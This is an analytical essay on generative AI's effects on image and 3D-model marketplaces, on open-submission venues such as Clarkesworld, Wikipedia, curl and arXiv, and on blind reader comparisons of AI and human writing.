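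A search for "tennis ball" could therefore bring up AI images, while a search for "Starbucks" could not. Goldberg and Lam treated 1,841 search terms as separate markets and used the 395 brand names as a comparison group, as the Pixiv study did with comic artists. The abstract of Goldberg's May 2026 talk, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Ryan Institute on Complexity, 2026), gives newer estimates for what appears to be the same site.

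| Monthly change in markets open to AI | 2025 paper | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
| New images, non-AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers, all | +89% | +47% |
| Active sellers, non-AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales, all | +48% | +82% |
| Sales, non-AI | −32% | −28% |
| Measured quality | +1% | +10% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's logarithmic estimates into percentages, so its figures differ from those in Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, which reports rises of 78% in images and 39% in sales.

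The fall in non-AI sales is a firmer finding than the rise in total sales. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that any sale happened in the month of upload. When they spread sales over later months, the rise in total sales shrank to 13%, while non-AI sales still fell by 34%.

The remaining sellers of non-AI images lost income too. Non-AI sales fell by 32% and the number of people offering such images fell by 22%, so the average remaining seller sold roughly 12% less at the same price. The 22% includes photographers who switched entirely to AI and may be earning as much as before.

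Competition can't explain the whole fall, because uploads of non-AI images had already dropped by 14% in the six months between the announcement and the opening, when the site had few AI images. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) describes research by Huang, Fu and Ghose in which artists posted less on a platform that launched an AI image tool and more on one that banned AI images. So some artists may have stopped posting in protest, and some of the missing pictures probably moved to another site, in which case the public lost fewer pictures than the site did.

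### What "quality" means in these figures

Goldberg and Lam measure an image's quality by predicting whether it will sell. They used a Google model to turn each image into a list of about 1,000 numbers that represent its content and appearance. They then trained a program on images from before the policy change to predict, from those numbers and the image's tags, whether an image had sold. The program's prediction for a new image is its quality score. Given one sold and one unsold image, the program scores the sold one higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

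The average score of new images rose by 0.45 points from 49.4, the 1% increase shown in the table. The average for non-AI images rose by only 0.12 points. Goldberg concludes that weaker sellers left and better ones stayed.

A high score means an image resembles those buyers chose before AI. Image generators learn from huge numbers of existing pictures, so they should do well on this test. The scoring program cannot recognise a good picture of a kind that nobody had sold before.

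The finding on variety has a similar weakness. Goldberg and Lam measured how widely new images were spread around the typical older image for the same search term, and found that the spread grew. But it would also grow if thousands of similar AI images clustered far from the old ones. According to the 2026 abstract, AI images are heavily concentrated, and other sellers have responded by moving into niches.

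A sale is evidence only that someone found the picture useful. In a field test by Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), AI-made banner ads drew up to 50% more clicks than a professional stock photo. A banner or blog illustration works if a reader notices it for a second, so depth hardly affects whether it sells. A Pixiv bookmark is a slightly better sign of depth, because people save pictures they expect to look at again.

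### Why 3D models sold differently

CGTrader is a marketplace with more than two million 3D models for games, videos and 3D printing. Its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) covers June 2025 to May 2026, roughly the first year in which the site accepted models made with AI. AI-made models made up 17.6% of uploads but 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* reported that almost no one was buying them, and Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, contrasted the figures with the findings of Goldberg and Lam.

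As with songs and web pages, it is fairer to compare AI-generated models' share of purchases with their share of the whole catalogue than with their share of new uploads. CGTrader reports that listings grew by 18.5% over the year. If that describes the whole catalogue, the year's AI uploads made up about 2.7% of it at year's end (17.6% of 18.5, divided by 118.5). AI-generated models' share of purchases rose from about 1% to about 3.5% over the same year, so by then they were selling at least in proportion to their numbers.

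They were cheap, though, at about 42% of the average price. A better test would compare them with human-made models uploaded in the same months, but CGTrader hasn't published those sales figures.

The site shows signs of dilution. Purchases rose by 5.1% while the average price fell by 9.7%, so total revenue fell by about 5% and was spread across 18.5% more listings. AI can only be part of the cause, because more than four-fifths of the new models were not AI-made. Top-rated models kept about 65% of the revenue from models for screen use, and prices fell most for the lowest-rated work.

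Buyers did complain about quality. In CGTrader's survey, 20% had tried AI-generated 3D models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only after heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well. A buyer can judge a stock image from a thumbnail because it only has to look right, but a 3D model also has to work. For example, a print fails if the model lacks a closed surface or the correct scale, and a preview may not show these faults.

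CGTrader's rankings probably add to the gap. Its chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, told 404 Media that they rely on signals such as past sales and buyers' ratings, which new items lack. The company also has conflicting interests in how it presents the figures, because it depends on human designers, whom its announcement congratulates, but is also developing AI tools for them with the Chinese company Tencent.

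### Fewer uploads and good work

Neither study shows directly that there is less good work. Kim and colleagues ranked artists by how often they posted, so the 15% fall among the top 1% could be mostly quick sketches. An artist who posts nine careful drawings instead of ten hurried ones would count as a 10% loss. The fall in bookmarks per illustration isn't direct evidence either, because drawings can attract fewer viewers without being worse.

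A more serious loss may take years to appear if beginners give up before they become skilled. Artists improve with practice, and many need some income or attention to keep going. Both studies count either total output or work by people who had already started, and neither follows beginners to see how many continue. The 7% rise among Pixiv's less active illustrators is mildly reassuring, but it covers only six months. On the stock site, sales of non-AI images also became concentrated among fewer sellers, which suggests that some of those who left had sold a good deal.

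The evidence of crowding out is still stronger for images than for books, where the number of human-written titles held steady. In both image markets, AI pictures competed with human-made ones for the same viewers or buyers, and human creators produced less. It is unknown how much of the lost output was worth having.

### Whether the findings still hold

The Pixiv data end in March 2023 and the stock-site data in early 2024. Image models have since become much better, and many can now keep a character consistent from one picture to the next. Comic artists may therefore now face the competition that illustrators faced in 2022, and they would no longer make a good comparison group. The improvements should also make AI pictures closer substitutes for human ones, which suggests larger losses than the two studies found.

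The stock site's gains are less likely to have lasted, because buyers can now make many pictures themselves, which could reduce its sales. Goldberg and Lam thought buyers were unlikely to do this because they pay for clear copyright as much as for the picture. Platforms have also changed their rules. In May 2023, Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers can filter out AI work, which may have given human artists back some attention.

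More recent evidence on artists' incomes comes mainly from surveys. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 visual artists, vetted by portfolio or recruited through trusted contacts, between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those who answered, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 43% were neutral, while 80% felt they competed with it. A few reported the opposite, including an illustrator who said AI art had brought in more customers for handmade work.

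The artists volunteered for a survey about AI's effects on their work, and 99% of them disliked generative AI, so the 54% is probably too high for the profession as a whole. The survey also can't separate AI from other causes of a bad year. A proper test could apply Kim and colleagues' method to tax or payment records, from 2018 to the present, for illustrators, comic artists and people in trades less exposed to AI.

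## Magazines, software projects and archives that take open submissions

Amazon and Pixiv publish nearly everything people upload and let the public choose among it. Magazines, research archives and software projects usually have someone read each submission first, so the main harm of AI text there is the time it takes from reviewers.

### What a flood costs the person reading it

Suppose a magazine editor spends five minutes on each of 1,000 submissions a month, which takes about 83 hours. Another 500 submissions would add 42 hours. If the editor still has only 83 hours, 500 pieces go unread each month, and after six months the backlog is 3,000 pieces, or three months' reading. Every new story, whoever wrote it, then waits three months to be read.

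The time this takes depends on how quickly the editor can recognise a bad submission. At 30 seconds each, the extra 500 would take only about four hours. Machine text that looks competent therefore takes a reviewer far longer to reject than obvious junk.

### Clarkesworld and Wikipedia

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, pays by the word and reads stories from anyone. Its editor, Neil Clarke, bans people who submit plagiarised or machine-written work. He banned about ten people a month before ChatGPT and about 100 in January 2023. By 20 February he had received about 500 machine-written stories and 700 genuine ones that month, and he closed submissions. He blamed online guides that promised easy money from ChatGPT. Clarke found the machine-written stories bad and easy to spot, but there were too many for him to handle.

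Neil Clarke reopened Clarkesworld to submissions in March 2023 with his own screening software. It moves suspicious stories to the back of the queue, where a person still reads them, so a story flagged by mistake waits longer but isn't rejected for being flagged. Clarke didn't trust commercial AI detectors because they made errors, and he worried that fees or identity checks would keep out new and foreign writers. The magazine doesn't accept stories written, developed or improved with AI, and its guidelines warn that people who submit them may be banned.

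Wikipedia lets people publish first and relies on volunteers to clean up afterwards, so readers see bad pages when the volunteers fall behind. In August 2025 the editors of the English edition agreed that administrators may delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it was clearly written by a language model and nobody reviewed it. The accepted signs include remarks addressed to the person who typed the prompt and references to works that don't exist. A volunteer can check for these in a minute or two, which brings the effort of removing a page closer to the effort of generating it.

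In March 2026 the editors went further and barred people from using language models to write or rewrite articles. They kept two exceptions, both with human checking, for light copy-editing of an editor's own text and for translation. They also cautioned in the rule against punishing someone for writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot. A careful person can still break the rule without being caught, but has probably also checked the references.

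### Paid bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all contain it. From April 2019 the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a real security flaw through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, followed the scheme's decline on his blog up to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. In the first five and a half years, 15% of the 477 reports described a real vulnerability and another 19% an ordinary bug. The team could dismiss most of the rest within minutes.

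In 2025 the share of curl's security reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By July about a fifth of that year's reports were obvious AI slop, and Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person team half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At one real flaw in 20 reports, the team spent 30 to 240 hours to find each one. Some members had about three hours a week for curl, so a single bad report could use up all of that time.

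Stenberg tried asking reporters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. On 31 January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg suspected the money had attracted much of the slop. The money can't be the whole explanation, because according to HackerOne's figures, other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, saw no comparable rise.

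The project briefly took reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and then went back to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026). In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, he said that since the return, reports had been arriving at about double the 2025 rate and 15% to 16% of them had described real vulnerabilities, a share as high as before AI. Almost every report showed signs of AI use. In *ignore the slop* he declines to call these reports slop, because they are typically accurate, though much too long.

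curl had stopped paying just before the reports improved, so the end of the bounty could be the cause. Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. He asked other maintainers in an informal poll, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend. They can't all have ended a bounty that winter, so better tools are the more likely cause. Removing the money may still have kept away people who would have used the same tools carelessly.

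### arXiv's monthly limit

arXiv is an archive where scientists post papers before other experts have formally reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is a real piece of research in the right category. The archive received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the archive's announcement of its new limit. The latest month also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions had already doubled in the eight years before 2024, mostly without AI, but the next doubling took only two.

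arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards. Its complaint is about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies that authors split into several papers, and dense AI-written texts. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. That is crowding out in a mild form, since the papers appear in the end.

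In late 2025 arXiv stopped taking computer science review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them. Since 21 January 2026 first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Library Learning Space, 2026). A university email address used to be enough. In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026).

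Like Wikipedia's deletion rule, arXiv's ban punishes people for not reading their own text, which is easier to prove than AI authorship. Someone must still find the evidence, and a critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubts that arXiv's staff can do this for so many papers.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at any time, across all subjects. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while the archive improves its moderation tools. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions that October.

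Total submissions rose 4.4% from September to October, compared with an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is weak evidence, because submissions also vary with the academic calendar. The total is also a poor test of the limit, because if a few authors took up much of the moderators' time, stopping them could shorten the queue while everyone else's submissions kept growing. Figures on how long papers wait would show whether the limit has worked.

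### Who pays for each remedy

These institutions have tried or considered most of the obvious remedies, and each puts part of the cost on honest people.

| Remedy | Where | Honest people who bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on submissions | arXiv | Productive people who submit alone |
| Entry fee | curl considered it | People with little money, or no easy way to pay from abroad |
| Ban | arXiv, Clarkesworld, curl | Authors whom a reviewer wrongly accuses |
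| Endorsement or invitation | arXiv | Newcomers who don't know anyone in the field |
| Automated screening | Clarkesworld, curl's code contributions | Authors whom the software misjudges |
| Ending payment | curl | Skilled people who relied on the money |
| Closing | Clarkesworld, curl | Everyone with something to submit |

arXiv's limit counts only the person who presses the submit button, not the co-authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit who used Anthropic's Claude to organise her draft, points out that a business selling fake papers can do the same. A group of ten researchers can post 20 papers a month, while a student working alone who wants to post three thesis chapters has to hold one back. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, so one unlucky decision costs the student half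 a month's allowance.

Counting every co-author would close the loophole, but a junior researcher could be unable to post a paper because a senior colleague had already posted twice. Avasthi would rather have arXiv act against the few authors who cause the trouble. But moderators would first have to read enough bad papers to identify those authors, and a limit saves them that reading.

Bans work best against people with a reputation to protect. A year's ban from arXiv hurts a physicist, but someone who wants quick money from a magazine or a bug bounty can return the next day under another name. HackerOne's scoring system, which lowers a reporter's reputation after bad reports, had the same weakness at curl. Endorsement solves this by requiring a reputation before the first submission. This keeps out throwaway accounts but also honest beginners. An endorser who doesn't know the applicant must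 either read the work or refuse.

Writers without a reputation could still submit if a magazine took a $10 deposit and returned it to anyone who had plainly made an effort. Sending five hundred machine-written stories would then cost $5,000. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because international payments and disputes would add work, and because a deposit would deter some people who had found real flaws. The first objection is weaker for a magazine, which has to handle writers' payments anyway. The second is just as strong, since a writer without a bank card can't pay even a refundable deposit.

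Automated screening does the least harm when software can test the submission itself and doesn't have to guess who wrote it. Every change proposed to curl's code, whether from a newcomer or an expert, must pass about 200 automatic checks before a maintainer looks at it, and Stenberg says AI slop has not been a problem there. No such test exists for a short story. Research papers fall in between. Avasthi proposes that authors attach their raw data, code and records of what AI tools did, so that software can recalculate the statistics and check the references. That would catch a paper with no real research behind it, but the software couldn't judge whether a sound result is worth a moderator's time.

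### When the submissions are numerous and good

In spring 2026, curl was an early example of what happens when AI-assisted submissions become good but their number doesn't fall. In May, Stenberg was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Good reports took longer to handle than bad ones because, once the team confirms a flaw, it has to judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish an explanation.

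Suppose a bad report takes an hour to dismiss and a real one takes ten hours to deal with. The team then needs 145 hours for 100 reports if five are real, and 470 hours for 200 reports if 30 are real. The work more than triples when the number of reports doubles, but the extra hours spent on real flaws make curl safer.

People still have to check the findings of even strong AI tools. In May 2026, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl's code and sent the team a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and dismissed the other three.

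Stenberg wrote that security reports had pushed aside everything else in the project and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026) he announced that curl would take no vulnerability reports in July, except from people with paid support contracts. He later called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026).

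Shutting out good reports left real flaws in curl unrepaired for up to a month, whereas shutting out slop had done the project little harm. Stenberg had warned that attackers could find those flaws with the same tools. The reports soon resumed. Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the 14 October release was to fix 22 vulnerabilities, and that the team had brought it forward by a few weeks because one was serious.

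Software has one advantage, because a flaw is gone once someone fixes it. A developer of HAProxy, another widely used program, commented under *High-Quality Chaos* that maintainers were working through a backlog of old bugs and might get fewer reports afterwards. Stenberg is less sure, because each new feature brings new mistakes.

Stories don't run out in this way. Suppose a magazine prints eight stories a month and receives 100 that are good enough, so each has an 8% chance of appearing. If AI brings in another 100 of the same standard, each writer's chance falls to 4%. Readers lose nothing, and may gain if the editor can pick a better eight. But an editor who has to choose between 200 good stories in limited time may be tempted to start with the writers she knows. A beginner would then be worse off than during the flood of bad stories, when a good one stood out.

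arXiv has no fixed number of pages to fill, so it could in principle accept every sound paper. Avasthi argues that it should, and that small, unfinished results are worth posting because they help other laboratories sooner. On her account the limit ties the scientific record to the number of hours that volunteers can give. This is a fair description of the policy, and it would be a strong objection if moderators were the only people short of time. Scientists also have to find the papers that matter to them, however, and faster moderation would leave them with more to search through.

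Hiring more reviewers would not burden submitters. Stenberg has asked the companies that build curl into their products to pay for more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change.

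## Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

Researchers have tested the claim that AI output lacks depth mainly with blind comparisons, in which people judge texts without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them. Most ordinary readers in these experiments could not pick out the AI texts, and many liked them better. Trained writers preferred human work, except when researchers had trained the model on books by the writers it was imitating.

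### ChatGPT's poems and famous poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known experiments in the journal Scientific Reports in 2024. They took five lesser-known poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T.S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath, and asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style. Davis (2024) notes in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that they used the first five poems it produced for each poet, regardless of quality.

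In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five AI imitations, and said which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, according to the journalist Max Read in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*. Over more than 16,000 guesses, random guessing would almost certainly have come within a percentage point or so of 50%, so the readers must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The five poems readers were least likely to think human were all by real poets, according to Nature Asia's press release *AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*.

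In the second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who didn't know whether the poems were by people or AI rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

Porter and Machery attribute these results to the AI poems being easier to understand. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most, and many seem to have mistaken difficult poems for machine-generated nonsense. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that readers most often mistook Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" for AI work, and that one of them complained it made no sense. In ChatGPT's imitation of Plath, by contrast, the speaker says outright that she is sad and that her emotions weigh on her chest. Porter and Machery accept that the human poems reward close study in a way that the AI poems may not.

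Davis, a computer scientist, found the AI poems banal and easy to recognise. Nearly all had a regular beat, and most had four-line stanzas with simple rhymes. He devised a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies about 88% of the human poems and about 88% of the AI poems. He thinks readers who had seen five examples of each kind beforehand would have scored very high. He also found that one of ChatGPT's "Chaucer" poems was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers who thought a person wrote it were correct.

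### Imitating acclaimed novelists

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used stronger models and added expert judges. The AI competed against 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They were paid $75 a passage to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. Chakrabarty also led the study of genre-fiction sales on Amazon.

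GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers. These contained 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage whose content the imitation had to cover.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on chosen examples) for 30 living authors. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the summaries back into the passages, leaving out the passage that the competitors had to imitate.

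The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online judged the passages, but no writer judged their own work. Each judge saw a human and an AI passage side by side and chose the better written one. In a separate task, judges also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If *p* is the share of choices that went to the AI passage, the published figures fit the formula

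odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

The squaring makes a preference look larger than it is. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that judges chose the AI passage 74% of the time, which is a little under three times as often as the human one, not eight times. The table converts all the odds ratios to percentages in this way.

| Question and model | AI passage chosen by trained writers | AI passage chosen by general readers |
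|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted model | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, prompted model | 29% | 51% |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the trained writers' preference for the AI's prose, from 27% to 58%, though the data would fit anything from 52% to 63% for the second figure. The evidence on style is much firmer. General readers already preferred the prose of the prompted models, but they hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers).

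In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the same contest with a smaller group of 131 general readers. They report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the AI was fine-tuned, and AI writing in 62% afterwards. These figures are further from 50% because a majority vote of three experts decided each pair. If each expert independently has a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage, the majority will choose it 62% of the time.

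Experts preferred the human writing to that of the prompted models partly because of the models' habits, especially clichés. Fine-tuning removed most of these habits, which made the writing much harder to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Both Amazon book studies used other versions of Pangram, so a self-published novelist who had fine-tuned a model could have passed as a human author in them.

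Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers in the study would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This comparison excludes the work of turning raw passages into a coherent novel, which could take a person months.

In their written reasons, general readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the passage explained too much.

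Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of the writers which of the passages they had chosen were written by AI. One was "pretty horrified". Another, who had been reading mainly for readability, worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. If a trained writer can choose a passage because it is easier to read, even an expert's blind choice is weak evidence of depth.

The contest also tested only part of what a novelist does. The summary provided for imitating Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* includes the narrator repeatedly watching footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower on September 11 and admiring her beauty and courage. That disturbing idea is Moshfegh's, whether a person or an AI writes the imitation. The human competitors were also imitators. The researchers left out the original authors' passages because judges might have recognised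 them or found them online.

### Other tests of short fiction

The New York Times ran a much larger but looser test in March 2026, a quiz that asked which of two passages read better. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI writing. According to FlowingData (2026), a statistics blog, the passages were short and isolated, so they didn't need to stay coherent for long, and longer ones would probably favour human writers for now.

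*Bot or not*, a study co-written by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, used whole stories. In its first experiment, 1,498 people each read one story, by a person or by ChatGPT, and those who read the AI story found it better and more absorbing than those who read the human one did. In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds and did no better than chance at telling them apart. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better than others, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. This fits Davis's view that readers need to know a machine's habits to recognise its work.

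In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally. They judged the stories blind on 11 aspects of creativity, and the AI stories scored significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration. Language models that judged the same stories strongly favoured the AI ones, so developers who use models in place of human readers will get misleading results.

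In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a quiz with eight stories of about 350 words each. Some were written by AI and the rest by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them. Readers could not reliably tell which stories AI had written and rated the AI stories higher, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*.

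Lawrence (2025) believes that a contest between 20,000-word novellas would have gone entirely to the humans, but he couldn't find enough willing writers or readers to try it. Such a contest would be valuable because most published tests use texts a reader can finish in a few minutes. A few AI novels have sold well on Amazon, which is some evidence about longer work. But people may have planned or edited those books, and buyers didn't compare them side by side with human novels.

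### How labels change ratings

People usually like a text less if they believe AI wrote it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 people. They told some readers that a piece of creative writing was by AI and others that it was by a person. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Changing the point of view, making the AI sound more human and describing the writing as a collaboration did not reliably remove the effect. Readers mainly seemed to find the labelled work less authentic, although in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, readers who weren't told who wrote the stories had rated the AI ones as more authentic. Appel, Malecki and colleagues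 describe an earlier experiment in which an AI label also made stories set in the present day less absorbing, with a smaller effect for science fiction.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how labels affect which of two texts people choose. They used an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose which version better matched each style.

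| What readers saw | Chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

The label therefore moved the choice by 13.7 percentage points (61.5 minus 47.8). Some of this may be respect for a famous name, because the human label included Queneau's name. Haverals and Martin also tested neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges.

Read suggests a different reason why people prefer AI writing in blind tests. He thinks readers may guess which text is human, often wrongly, and then prefer that one because they want to prefer human work. If so, the tests mostly measure how well people can identify human writing. This could be true of the Times quiz, whose readers knew that AI had written some of the passages.

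The experiments with labels count against beliefs about authorship as a general explanation for readers' preference for AI writing. Haverals and Martin's unlabelled group saw no mention of AI and still chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. Averaging the results for correct and swapped labels, which should roughly cancel out the labels' effects, gives 54.7%. In the first experiment in *Bot or not*, the researchers told every reader who had supposedly written the story. Readers rated either story higher if they believed a person wrote it, but they rated the AI story higher overall.

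In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on how 254 readers rated a 200-word AI story. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label. This gap of about 4% is close to what Raj and his colleagues found, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. Readers estimated that the story took 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human and six minutes when it was labeled as AI, and those who imagined more effort tended to enjoy it more.

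Abel and Johnson gave people half of an AI-written story, then measured how much of their pay they would give up, or how much dull transcription work they would do, to read the rest. Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it lower than those who didn't, but they would give up about as much pay or do about as much work to finish it.

Suspicion of AI use can have the same effect as an AI label. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors accused of using AI have lost publishing deals or seen shops withdraw their books. Most readers guess no better than chance, so the sound of the prose alone is poor evidence that an author used AI.

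### Prejudice, or a reasonable interest in the author

These results may reflect simple prejudice. The words are identical, so a reader who enjoys a story and then marks it down on learning that AI wrote it has let a belief about machines override their own experience. Porter and Machery's second experiment supports this interpretation. Readers who thought the poems were AI work rated them lower on 13 of 14 qualities. Those qualities included rhythm and sound, so the label lowered the ratings for at least one of these, although knowing who wrote a line doesn't change how it sounds.

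AI models show a similar bias. When Haverals and Martin gave 13 of them the same task, labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 points, far more than they shifted people's. The models probably learned this bias in training, since they presumably have no personal wish to hear from a human being. Some people may have learned it in a similar way from one another.

The other reading is that a story or poem is partly something one person tells another. A poem about the death of a child means something different if the poet lost a child, if the poet invented the loss, or if nobody had any feelings about it. A reader who rates the last one lower for meaning after learning this is responding to a relevant fact. Readers have long cared about such facts, and they object when a publisher sells an invented memoir as true, even if it is well written.

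Belief about the author also affects how hard readers look for meaning. Haverals and Martin cite an experiment in which readers saw the same metaphors credited to a famous poet or to a computer program. Readers found more meaning in the metaphors credited to the poet and interpreted them more richly. Giving the poet more attention is reasonable when time is short, because a strange phrase is more likely to reward close reading if a good poet wrote it than if an unreliable program did. But it also means that an AI label can lead readers to miss depth that is there.

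Both readings are probably partly right. Separate ratings for each quality could show how much each reading explains, because lower ratings for authenticity or meaning can be reasonable, while lower ratings for rhythm are hard to defend. But the studies mostly report averages over many qualities, which combine the two.

The result that matters more in practice depends on whether buyers know a book contains AI text. Amazon doesn't tell them, so they choose under conditions closer to the blind tests. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest a clear label might reduce competition with human authors, but they did not test this. They also note readers might still choose the AI book if it is much cheaper.

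### What a blind preference shows about depth

Contrary to popular belief, the experiments show that people can't always tell AI writing from human writing, though some people may be able to. Davis's rule and the better scores of people who know AI suggest that readers can learn to tell the difference, at least until the models' style changes. Read expects preferences to change as well, because people who associate smooth prose with machines may begin to value awkward prose.

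These preferences are weaker evidence about depth because participants in most of the tests read a short text only once. Todasco and Cesare's participants spent about five minutes on the whole study, including the questions. Porter and Machery's explanation is that the complexity that makes a poem worth studying also put readers off on a first reading. If so, a quick blind test can favour the shallower poem.

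The literary critic I.A. Richards showed something similar long before AI, when he gave his students 13 poems without the poets' names, as he described in *Practical Criticism* (1929). In George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, several students praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was received coldly. Donne's reputation was at its height then, and Orwell thought most of the students would have admired the sonnet if they had known who wrote it.

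Chatbots also have an advantage in these tests because their training includes almost the same exercise. People choose the better of two answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what they choose. And because each reader sees only a few AI texts, the tests can't show whether the hundredth would seem as fresh as the first.

A better test would use complete stories or poems, written for the occasion so that nobody could recognise them. Readers would rate each work after a first reading, then read it again a week later and a month later without learning who wrote it. The result to look at is the change in ratings:

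advantage of human work on rereading = (*H*₃ − *H*₁) − (*A*₃ − *A*₁)

*H* and *A* are the average ratings of the human and AI works, numbered by reading. If the human stories rose from 4.4 to 4.9 out of 7 on rereading while the AI stories fell from 4.8 to 4.3, the first reading would favour the AI stories by 0.4 points, but the human stories would have gained a full point relative to them by the last. The researchers could also ask readers what they noticed the third time that they had missed the first, and which works they chose to keep.

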